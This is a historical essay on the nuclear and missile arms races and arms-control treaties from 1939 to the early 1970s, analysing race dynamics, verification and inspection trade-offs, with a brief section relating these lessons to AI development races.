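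Einstein (1939) ended by reporting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that the son of a senior German official, von Weizsäcker, belonged to a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American uranium experiments. The evidence was thin, and the letter had little immediate effect. The US government's first grant for uranium research was $6,000.

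The project grew because Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated in the spring of 1940 that a bomb might need only a few kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. They did not know whether Germany was working on such a bomb, but they thought no shelter could protect people from one, so the best defence was to be able to threaten retaliation with the same weapon. Roosevelt approved a large American effort in October 1941, and in 1942 the army took it over as the Manhattan Project.

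In Germany, meanwhile, the army was losing interest. According to the historian Mark Walker, its weapons office concluded after the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled in late 1941 that uranium research could not affect the outcome of the war, and handed the research to a civilian agency. At a meeting in June 1942, the physicist Werner Heisenberg told Albert Speer's delegation that he was sceptical about a bomb, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. But he also argued that Germany should continue its research because the Americans were probably doing the same. German officials therefore also heard the argument that they were in a race, but they gave Heisenberg only a research budget. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) cites an estimate of 10 million marks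 for the whole war, one two-hundredth of what Germany spent on the V-2 rocket.

Historians still disagree about how hard the German scientists tried. Walker thinks they did as much as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues think the scientists never understood how a bomb would work, so the German programme "was never started", rather than having failed. Popp and colleagues also calculate that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means, but that Germany might have been able to make a few bombs from plutonium, an artificial element bred in reactors, if it had begun a determined effort by about mid-1940.

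On either account there was no race after the summer of 1942, but Walker judges that the two countries' research was roughly level until then. When Roosevelt made his decision, he had good reason to fear a German bomb and no access to the German records that could have reassured him.

### Why the project went on

A US Army unit called Alsos followed the Allied armies across Europe to look for German nuclear work. In late November 1944 it reached Strasbourg, where its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, went through the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the official's son Einstein had mentioned. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near one. The unit eventually collected some 400 secret reports but, according to Popp and colleagues, found no trace of even a preliminary stage of bomb development.

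The physicist Joseph Rotblat had joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler from using a bomb, and he asked to leave when that reason disappeared. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had shocked him in March 1944 by remarking over dinner at the Los Alamos laboratory that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The slow pace of the work had also made him less worried about a German bomb, since he thought the Germans would need at least as long as the Americans. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

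Rotblat asked others why they stayed. The most common answer was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped, but worried about their careers. Rotblat thought that these people were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work. After he announced that he was leaving, the security officers forbade him to discuss his reasons with anyone.

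The project had also reached the stage where additional bombs would cost little. Its workforce had peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944, and the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, had started up that September. Reactors of this kind make about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power. Three 250-megawatt reactors could therefore make about 560 grams a day, or the 6.3 kilograms needed for one bomb in about 11 days. Stopping in December 1944 would have meant abandoning this capacity after paying for most of it, while Japan was still fighting.

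Some evidence suggests that the race had been a prisoner's dilemma all along. Groves's remark fits that reading, because if the real rival was the Soviet Union, a monopoly was worth having for its own sake. As early as May 1943, the committee that oversaw the project had discussed where to drop the first bomb and favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk. But many of the scientists saw the race as Rotblat did, and nearly all of them stayed anyway. Their staying is better evidence of how hard it is to leave a large project than of what they wanted when they joined.

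### Hiroshima and the plan for international control

In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, chaired by James Franck and with Szilard among its members, asked the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. The Franck Report based this request on a forecast that Soviet scientists could repeat the American work within a few years, however well the Americans kept their secrets. If so, the United States would soon need an international agreement to control the bomb, and other countries would be unlikely to trust a government that had secretly built such a weapon and then used it on a city. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of many countries.

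Four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, replied a few days later that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. A high-level committee had already advised using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. American bombers destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. Estimates of the deaths by the end of the year range from about 110,000 to 210,000. Japan surrendered a few days after the second bombing, and historians still argue over how much the bombs caused this and how much the Soviet attack on Japanese forces that began on 9 August did.

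Fear for national survival doesn't explain the atomic bombings, just as it doesn't explain the bombing of Tokyo. No American official thought in August 1945 that Japan could destroy the United States. President Truman justified the bomb by saying it would shorten the war and save lives, which is an argument from military necessity. On 10 August he ordered that nobody use another bomb without his express permission, and told his cabinet that he disliked the thought of killing another 100,000 people. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since.

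The United States then offered to give up its monopoly under certain conditions. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage everything that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to reactors. The authority could inspect any country, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

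Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the same steps in the opposite order. All countries would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, then discuss controls. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own project while the Americans still had bombs, while Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing. Under each plan, the other side would have had to hold back alone for a time, the outcome that Jervis thought states fear most.

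Americans doubted that a state as secretive as the Soviet Union would allow real inspection. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, within two weeks of Hiroshima, and he expected the United States to control the votes in any international authority. The Americans did little to reassure him, and they exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini atoll in July 1946, during the talks. Ten countries on the UN commission voted for the American plan that December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended it. Jervis's idea of splitting a bargain into small steps might have helped, but neither government seriously tried it.

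### A weapon without limit

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and many in Washington wanted to respond by building a more powerful bomb. The "Super", or hydrogen bomb, would use an atomic bomb to set off fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, and designers could make the bomb almost as powerful as they liked by adding more of it. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to start an all-out effort to build the Super.

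At the end of October the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, advised against developing the hydrogen bomb, and all eight members who attended agreed. They expected it to release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs and damage 20 to 100 times the area, since area grows roughly as the two-thirds power of energy. They thought a concentrated effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, but were not sure that the bomb would destroy more per dollar than ordinary atomic bombs.

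The members objected that the Super was too large for any military target, so using it would mean setting out to kill civilians on a vast scale. They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. In the same report they urged the commission to study ways of producing more bomb material and to work harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

A majority of six members, including Oppenheimer and the president of Harvard, James Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon whatever the Soviet Union did. They hoped to set an example that would put "some limitations on the totality of war". Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who signed a separate statement, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted to invite other countries to join in a mutual pledge to renounce it.

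Fermi and Rabi also had an answer to the inspection problem that had defeated Baruch. All the members agreed that only a test explosion could confirm that a design worked, and a very large explosion is hard to hide. American aircraft had just detected the Soviet test from its fallout. A pledge not to develop the bomb could therefore work without inspectors, because a state that broke it would have to reveal the violation by testing before it had a weapon it could trust.

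The majority expected the objection that the Soviets might build the weapon anyway. They replied that an American programme would not deter them, and that the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its large stock of atomic ones. In the terms of the earlier tables, they were saying that holding back while the rival races had a payoff far better than −98.

### Truman's decision

The physicist Edward Teller had wanted to build the Super since 1942 and now lobbied for it in Washington. Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, wrote to Truman in November that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds. The Joint Chiefs of Staff considered it foolish to call one weapon more immoral than another, since war itself was immoral. They wrote that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb and the United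 States not to.

The commissioners split three to two against the programme. In a report to Truman, reprinted in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*, they said they could not settle the question among themselves. On 31 January 1950 three senior advisers met Truman for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the hydrogen bomb, and when the advisers said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. He announced the same day that work on the bomb would continue.

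Truman asked whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb, and opponents of the American programme had already conceded that they might. The two sides disagreed about how much harm a Soviet lead would do. In 1950 the United States had roughly 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union about five.

### Would the Soviets have held back?

Soviet physicists had been studying fusion weapons since about 1946, with some help from Klaus Fuchs, a spy at Los Alamos. In June 1948, more than a year before the American debate, the Soviet government ordered work on a hydrogen bomb, and a new group in Moscow began calculations. Within months, one of its members, Andrei Sakharov, proposed a workable design that alternated layers of uranium and fusion fuel. The Soviet Union tested it in August 1953, with a yield of about 400 kilotons.

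Sakharov, who later became a dissident and had no reason to defend Stalin, wrote in his memoirs that nothing would have dissuaded the Soviet leaders. He thought they would have seen American restraint as either a trick or stupidity, and gone ahead either way. This counts heavily against the majority's hope of leading by example, but less against Fermi and Rabi. Nobody asked Stalin to pledge not to test. He probably would have refused, but the existence of Soviet research does not prove it, because American scientists had also been studying the Super for years.

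In 1952 another panel under Oppenheimer, advising the State Department on disarmament, suggested postponing the first American test of a hydrogen bomb to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither side would explode one. By then Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had found a design likely to work. The test was due a few days before the presidential election, and the panel thought a new president should make such a decision. The proposal carried little risk, because the United States would have detected a Soviet test and could soon have carried out its own. But the defense secretary, Robert Lovett, rejected the idea outright, and on 1 November 1952 the Americans exploded a device of about 10 megatons, some 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

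Two weeks later the United States also tested an ordinary fission bomb of about 500 kilotons, at least as powerful as the device the Soviets exploded the next summer. If the United States had renounced the Super in 1949, it would therefore still have had a bomb roughly equal to the first Soviet hydrogen bomb when that appeared, and could have built a larger one in response. The physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that the committee's advice had been basically correct, according to the summary at the start of his *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*.

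So Strauss was probably right about Soviet conduct, and the committee was probably right that the United States could safely wait. The Soviet Union exploded a true multi-stage bomb of 1.6 megatons in November 1955. No one knows how long that would have taken without an American programme to catch up with.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States in about half an hour. Two months later a similar rocket put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. In November the Gaither Report, written by a committee of experts, warned President Eisenhower that a few hundred Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to retaliate. In December American intelligence agencies wrote that the Soviet test programme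 had very high priority and might be a crash effort.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by declaring in February 1959 that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written for the CIA, reports that the agency's analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. Khrushchev was bluffing. He presumably hoped the boast would make the Americans more cautious, but it also gave advocates of American missiles their best argument.

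The intelligence agencies disagreed about how to interpret the lack of evidence for a large Soviet missile force. By August 1959 the Soviets had carried out 25 test flights, fewer than the 30 to 40 that a panel of outside experts had expected, and the panel dropped the idea of a Soviet crash programme. In April 1960 a working group finished examining about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but American intelligence had seen no sign of them.

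The Air Force replied that the search had missed the missiles. The chief of Army intelligence objected to this method in a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, which appears in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, arguing that ignoring negative evidence led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

An example with invented numbers shows why he was right. Suppose an analyst thinks a large and a small Soviet programme equally likely. A search would find no sites 40 percent of the time if the programme were large, and 90 percent of the time if it were small. After one failed search, the chance that the programme is large falls from 50 percent to about 31 percent, and after a second, independent failure to about 16 percent. It stays at 50 percent only if a search is no more likely to find a large programme than a small one. The Air Force was claiming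 something close to this, and it had a strong interest in the answer because it would operate most of the American missiles.

In August 1960 the director of the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 400 launchers by mid-1963. The Air Force expected 700, and the Army and Navy expected 200. Senator John Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in that year's presidential campaign.

Better evidence came within months. The first successful spy satellite photographed Soviet territory that August, and another photographed an ICBM site in December. In the spring of 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told his British and American contacts that the missile gap was a hoax. The agencies drastically cut their figures in a September estimate (Office of the Historian, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961).

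| Date of estimate | Soviet launchers in 1961 | Air Force figure | Soviet launchers in mid-1963 | Air Force figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
| Later count | 4 | | 91 | |

The United States had about 40 ICBMs in mid-1961, so the missile gap was about ten to one in its favour, not counting its submarine missiles.

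The Soviets had not necessarily chosen restraint. Their first ICBM was a huge rocket that had to be fueled shortly before launch, and they built only a few while they worked on a better one. In September 1961, American analysts still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. They also estimated that the Soviet Union already had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. Penkovsky warned that the ICBMs would come eventually. Predictions of a missile gap were wrong about the timing, and about whether the Soviets were ready to put the ability to strike first above everything else.

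### Building after the gap had closed

The agencies issued their new estimate on 21 September 1961. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, drew up his plan for American nuclear forces two days later, according to the National Security Archive's *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces* (1961). *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended increasing the number of ICBMs and submarine missiles more than fifteenfold, from 122 in 1961 to 1,887 in 1967.

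McNamara knew that the Soviets were behind. He put their force at 25 to 50 launchers and expected 200 to 400 by mid-1964. But he noted that the United States would then have about 850 ICBMs and would be level with the Soviet Union even if the Air Force's most pessimistic figure proved correct. He was still using the Air Force's forecast to judge how many missiles were enough, although new evidence had badly undermined it.

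The plan was moderate compared with what the armed services wanted. The Air Force and Navy asked for 3,569 missiles by 1967, at an extra cost of about $10 billion over five years. McNamara's staff calculated that, in the middle case for that year, either the planned force or the larger one would destroy 79 percent of the industrial floor space in the largest Soviet cities after absorbing a Soviet attack. The larger force would do better only against military targets such as missile sites. McNamara refused to try to build a force that could disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, partly because he thought the Soviets would find it intolerable and might start an arms race.

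To Soviet leaders, 1,887 missiles could look very much like such a force, whatever McNamara intended. This is a nearly pure case of the security dilemma. According to McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers in underground silos and 656 launchers on Polaris submarines by September 1967. McNamara conceded that year that the United States would not have needed so many weapons if it had known more about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union matched the United States in ICBMs around the end of the decade.

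As in 1944, the Americans learned that their rival was not racing as they had feared, and kept building. This time there was a real Soviet programme to respond to, so a wish for superiority was not their only motive. But McNamara was confident of detecting a larger Soviet build-up in time to respond, so he could have built fewer missiles and waited, at little risk.

### Cautionary tales and the opposite mistake

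*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) treats Szilard and Daniel Ellsberg as warnings for people who work on AI. Ellsberg was an analyst at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force. He joined its permanent staff in 1959 and worked on the danger of a Soviet surprise attack, at first up to seventy hours a week. He did not join the pension scheme because he doubted he would live to collect it. In 1961 he learned how few missiles the Soviets had, and he later wrote that he and his colleagues had worked "conscientiously, obsessively, on a wrong problem".

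Belfield argues that in both cases able and well-meaning people started a sprint against an opponent who was not sprinting, and so brought about a dangerous technology sooner. Without the fear of Germany, the atomic bomb might have come a decade or so later. By then Stalin would have been dead, and international control might have had a better chance. This is speculation, as Belfield acknowledges, and it leaves out the possibility that Stalin would have got the bomb first. The argument is weaker for missiles, which both countries were already developing before anyone spoke of a gap.

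Belfield also gets the chronology wrong in two places. Following Ellsberg, Belfield dates the discovery that the Soviet Union had only four missiles to the June 1961 estimate, when the agencies still estimated 50 to 100. Belfield also presents the largest nuclear test in history, on 30 October 1961, as a response to an American speech nine days earlier that exposed Khrushchev's bluff, but Khrushchev had announced the test before the speech.

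Belfield's advice from these stories does not depend on such details. Belfield advises people to find out whether they are really in a race before they join one, to be wary when officials use secrecy to keep doubts from spreading, and to remember that a crash programme needs its scientists. Belfield fears that experts will one day support a sprint to build very advanced AI because they think a rival has a more than 10 percent chance of getting there first.

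Whether 10 percent is enough depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that racing reliably prevents defeat, that defeat does harm *L*, and that a needless race does harm *C*. If *q* is the chance that the rival is racing, racing makes sense when *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*. At 10 percent, defeat must be more than nine times as bad as a needless race. Frisch and Peierls could reasonably have believed that defeat by a Nazi bomb would be that much worse. This is harder to believe when the technology could destroy the side that builds it, because *C* is then very large as well.

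One reader replied to Belfield that it is easy to judge in hindsight, and that the scientists were right to act on what they knew in 1939. Belfield largely agreed, but said that better information in 1942 or 1957 would have been very valuable, and that the build-ups continued even after such information arrived. Another reader objected that two cases of overestimation prove little if the essay mentions underestimation only in passing. Belfield accepted this too, and said that the essay offered a warning and made no claim about which mistake is more common.

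The United States also underestimated the Soviets at times, a serious error that sped up the race as well. After the war, General Groves suggested that the Soviets might need up to twenty years to build an atomic bomb. On 20 September 1949 the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first one, although it had exploded three weeks earlier and other American officials were already studying the fallout. The United States still had far more bombs, but the surprise strengthened Teller and Strauss's case for the Super.

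## Limits that held and limits that were cheated, 1958 to 1991

While the United States and the Soviet Union were aiming thousands of missiles at each other, they also promised to stop testing nuclear bombs in the air, to leave their cities almost undefended against missiles, and to give up germ weapons. Both kept the promise about testing, and the one about defences held apart from one serious breach. The Soviet Union broke the promise about germ weapons from the day it took effect. How much each government could see of what the other was doing mattered more than distrust, which was deep on both sides throughout and so can't explain the difference.

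### Nuclear tests and the limits of detection

In the summer of 1958 scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out whether governments could police a ban on nuclear tests. They concluded that about 170 land stations and ten ships could detect explosions down to roughly five kilotons, a third the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then each announced a halt to testing while they negotiated a treaty. The moratorium began on 31 October 1958 and, apart from two Soviet tests in its first days, lasted almost three years.

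No country had signed an agreement to stop nuclear testing. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. The Soviet government said it would not test as long as the Western powers did not. This reciprocal pledge had a large loophole, because France had promised nothing and tested its first bomb in February 1960.

In July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that testing would resume in the autumn. Sakharov passed him a note arguing that this would help the Americans more, and Khrushchev answered in front of everyone that he would be a jellyfish if he listened to people like Sakharov. The Soviets began testing on 1 September and carried out more than fifty tests in about two months. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks, but did not start a large series of atmospheric tests until April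 1962. Kennedy said that the country would never again offer "an uninspected moratorium".

The Americans easily detected the Soviet tests, but they had missed the months of preparation that gave the Soviets their head start. When Kennedy accepted a ban in 1963, he therefore promised the military that the laboratories would stay ready to resume testing in the atmosphere. That readiness would not prevent the Soviets from cheating, but it reduced what the United States would lose if they did.

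Underground tests had prevented a wider ban. After studying their own explosions, American scientists found that many more earthquakes would look like bombs than the experts at Geneva had thought. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that an explosion in a big enough cavern might give off a signal up to 300 times weaker. Telling a bomb from an earthquake might therefore require an on-site inspection. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets would allow three. Coe and Vaynman (2019) write in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the two superpowers recognised from the start that inspectors could also gather military secrets. Soviet negotiators had objected that compulsory inspections would amount to espionage.

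The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, because each side could detect the banned tests without entering the other's territory. Fermi and Rabi had used the same reasoning in their proposed pledge on the hydrogen bomb.

Neither superpower tested in the air again, though radioactive gas from some underground tests drifted across borders, which the treaty forbade. The treaty spared people a great deal of fallout but hardly slowed weapons development. The two countries later carried out well over a thousand underground tests, including an American one of nearly five megatons in Alaska in 1971. A realist could reasonably say that they had given up only a way of testing their bombs. France and China did not sign and kept testing in the air, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

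### How much may an inspector see?

If the difficulty was detecting underground tests, more inspections should have solved it. Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely choose this solution. Fear of cheating doesn't seem enough to explain this, since a state could let the other side's inspectors go anywhere, and both would then save the cost of the arms race.

They answer that an inspector looking for forbidden weapons also sees other things, such as where the radar is weak or how many tanks actually run. For an agreement to work, inspection must reveal enough to deter the inspected state from cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use the information to attack or outbuild the other than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

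The formal model follows one state that could arm in secret and another that watches it. Let *λ* be the chance that one round of secret building succeeds, *τ* the chance that the watcher catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded, *G* the gain from succeeding rather than being punished, *k* the cost of trying, and *S* what both sides together save by having an agreement. Leaving out the model's discount for delay, the agreement is safe from secret cheating when

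[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the most that a cheating state can lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. With invented values of 0.1 for *λ*, 50 for *G*, 1 for *k* and 10 for *S*, the temptation is 4, so the watching state has to catch at least a third of unsuccessful attempts. If spies and satellites can catch that many, the two states can have what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, with no inspectors. Otherwise they need an open deal, and the second requirement puts a ceiling on *τ*. If inspections good enough to catch more than 60 percent would expose the inspected state to attack, an agreement is possible at any detection rate between a third and 60 percent. If the ceiling is 25 percent, no agreement is possible, because inspections safe enough to accept would catch too few attempts to deter cheating.

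The payoff table used earlier shows the same point more simply. In that table, holding back while the rival raced was worth 0, so a state had to put *p*, the chance of its rival's restraint, at 2/3 or more for restraint to do at least as well as racing. Suppose early warning lets the cheated state start its own programme in time, which raises the 0 to 1.5. Restraint is now worth 4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*), or 1.5 + 2.5*p*, and racing is still worth 2 + *p*, so restraint does at least as well once *p* reaches 1/3. If being cheated without warning would have meant destruction, scored at −98, the same warning lowers the required *p* from about 99 percent to 1/3.

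With an instant alarm, the cheated state would start racing at once and get 2, the same as in a mutual race. Restraint would then be worth 2 + 2*p*, which is never less than 2 + *p*, so the state would need no trust. Coe and Vaynman reach the same result in their own model and admit it sounds odd. If inspection were perfect and revealed nothing else, two states could strike a bargain however tempting it was to cheat.

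Now suppose that inspections also cost the inspected state something in exposed secrets, and subtract that loss from whatever it gets by holding back.

| Loss from exposed secrets | Trust needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.25 | 1/2 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1 |

A loss of 0.5 puts the state back at 2/3, where it would be without inspectors. If the loss is larger, letting inspectors in makes restraint harder.

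In the prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone brings 5, detection can make restraint the better choice only if it reduces the cheat's payoff as well as protecting the victim. With protection alone, restraint is worth 1.5 + 2.5*p* and racing 2 + 3*p*, so racing is better whatever the rival does. If a quick response also cuts the 5 to 3.5, racing is worth 2 + 1.5*p*, and restraint is better when *p* is above 1/2.

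Coe and Vaynman also find this trade-off before and after the Cold War. States were able to agree on the Washington Naval Treaty because anyone could see a battleship under construction. When governments discussed limits on armies and air forces in the early 1930s, Britain resisted inspection because its stocks had run dangerously low, and a minister worried that inspectors would see the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1990s Saddam Hussein blocked inspectors from his palaces, although Iraq had by then suspended its weapons programmes. The office that guarded the weapons secrets also protected him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

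### Missile defences and multiple warheads

In 1964 the United States proposed that both sides freeze their numbers of missiles and bombers and let inspectors check. The Soviets refused. American officials privately decided that they couldn't accept such inspections either, because Soviet visitors might learn how American warheads worked. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Americans sometimes proposed inspections they would not have considered safe for themselves, confident that Moscow would refuse and leave them with the moral high ground.

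Satellites then improved enough for the Americans to drop the demand for inspectors. Satellites could reliably count silos and missile submarines but not the missiles themselves, so the new negotiations, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), shifted to limiting launchers.

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two missile-defence sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site. The interim agreement, usually called SALT I, froze the number of launchers for five years. Each side would use its own satellites to check compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's.

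Restricting missile defences left both populations open to attack, and in Jervis's scheme defensive weapons are the ones that make rivals safer. But each superpower relied on being able to destroy the other's cities in retaliation, so a shield over those cities looked like preparation for striking first. The shield was also easy to offset. If every interceptor stops one warhead, an opponent can cancel out 100 interceptors with 100 more warheads, leaving the defender no safer than before. McNamara had argued in 1967 that building defences would only speed up the race.

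The two governments could sign without sharing this reasoning. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims in such negotiations (disarmament, stability and advantage) and shows that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the treaty on missile defences. Its officials could agree on a text while disagreeing about its purpose. In Maurer's account, Americans also favoured limits on the kinds of weapon where the Soviets were ahead.

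The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The worst known breach was a Soviet early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed such radars only on a country's edges, facing outwards, because one in the interior could help to direct a defence of the whole country. The United States spotted the radar by satellite in 1983, long before it was finished, and complained in public for years. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation, and the Soviets agreed to dismantle the radar.

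The negotiators left the most important new technology out of SALT I: multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which let one missile send warheads to several different targets. The United States first tested MIRVs in 1968 and began deploying them in June 1970, during the talks. That April it had proposed banning both testing and deployment, with inspectors. The Soviets, who had not tested any, proposed banning production and deployment but allowing testing. The American proposal would have preserved the American lead, while the Soviet one would have let Soviet engineers catch up under a production ban that nobody could check from outside the country.

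The limit on launchers therefore did not limit warheads.

| | Launchers | Separately aimed warheads |
|---|---|---|
| American land- and submarine-based missiles, early 1970 | 1,710 | 1,710 |
| The same force, late 1970s | 1,710 | about 7,300 |
| Soviet land-based missiles, 1972 | about 1,500 | about 1,500 |
| Soviet land-based missiles, mid-1980s | about 1,400 | about 6,400 |

The United States more than quadrupled its warheads without adding launchers by putting three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles. The Soviets then did almost the same with slightly fewer launchers than before.

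MIRVs also gave the attacker an advantage. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each enemy silo to be fairly sure of destroying it. With one warhead on each missile, it uses two missiles to destroy one. With ten, one missile can threaten five silos. By the early 1980s the Soviets had 308 very large missiles with ten warheads each, enough to aim two at every one of the 1,000 Minuteman silos and have more than a thousand left over. Many Americans who had wanted MIRVs now feared a first strike by Soviet ones. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American side of the talks, told reporters as early as December 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully in 1969 and 1970 about the implications of "a MIRVed world".

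Coe and Vaynman's theory accounts for only part of this failure. Satellites could not count the warheads under a nose cone, but each side could follow the other's flight tests by radar, and no government would rely on a MIRV it had never tested. A test ban alone might have worked as a closed deal, at least before the American tests were complete. But the Americans wanted to keep their lead, as rivals do in a prisoner's dilemma. They had also justified MIRVs as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, and they kept installing them after the treaty limited those defences to a token force.

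### An inspection that both sides could accept

In the early 1980s the superpowers were deploying missiles in and around Europe that could reach their targets within minutes. The missiles travelled on trucks, often at night, so satellites could not keep track of them. The United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". As US officials worked out what this would mean at home, they began to call it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have been entitled to visit a Kellogg's cereal factory. They were more worried about plants that made stealth aircraft. The CIA suggested doing without inspectors.

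A narrower problem remained. The Soviets wanted to go on making a long-range missile, the SS-25, at the same plant that had produced the forbidden SS-20. The two had the same first stage and looked alike from outside. If inspectors opened every canister that left the plant, they would learn far more about the SS-25 than the Soviets wanted them to know. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage, where the missiles differed, and showed little else. (The Soviets later complained that its images were several centimetres too large.)

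The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987 abolished a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. Coe and Vaynman treat it as the clearest case in which a milder trade-off between transparency and security made an open deal possible.

But the scanner doesn't explain why Moscow changed its mind. Soviet leaders had started to reconsider inspections in 1986, when they discussed them for conventional forces in Europe. At a Politburo meeting that August, Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, objected that foreigners would discover how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were and "see all that shame". The politicians overruled him. They had concluded that the generals were mostly hiding incompetence, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the new leader, had his own reasons for wanting someone to look inside the military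 factories.

The change of leader probably mattered at least as much as the new equipment. Vaynman has since made domestic upheaval central to her work. According to a summary of her latest book, New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can open the way to arms control. Her joint theory with Coe has a related weakness. How dangerous an inspection seems depends on who is judging, so the severity of the trade-off is hard to measure separately from a government's willingness to sign.

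### A ban without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had been arguing against them for years. According to Cross (2021), Kissinger, a former colleague now advising Nixon, ran into him and asked, "What shall we do about your thing?" Kissinger then passed Meselson's papers to Nixon, who was persuaded.

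Nixon was giving up less than it might appear. He told his speechwriter that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Germ weapons were also cheap enough for poor countries to copy, so the United States stood to lose if they became accepted. In the payoff table, he would have put the value of holding back alone well above 0.

Britain proposed a treaty on germ weapons, and the Soviet Union dropped its opposition in 1971. According to Leitenberg's testimony to a committee of Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the Americans and Soviets then removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for inspection. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention prohibited developing, making and stockpiling germ weapons. Governments signed it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. A state that suspected a violation could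 complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

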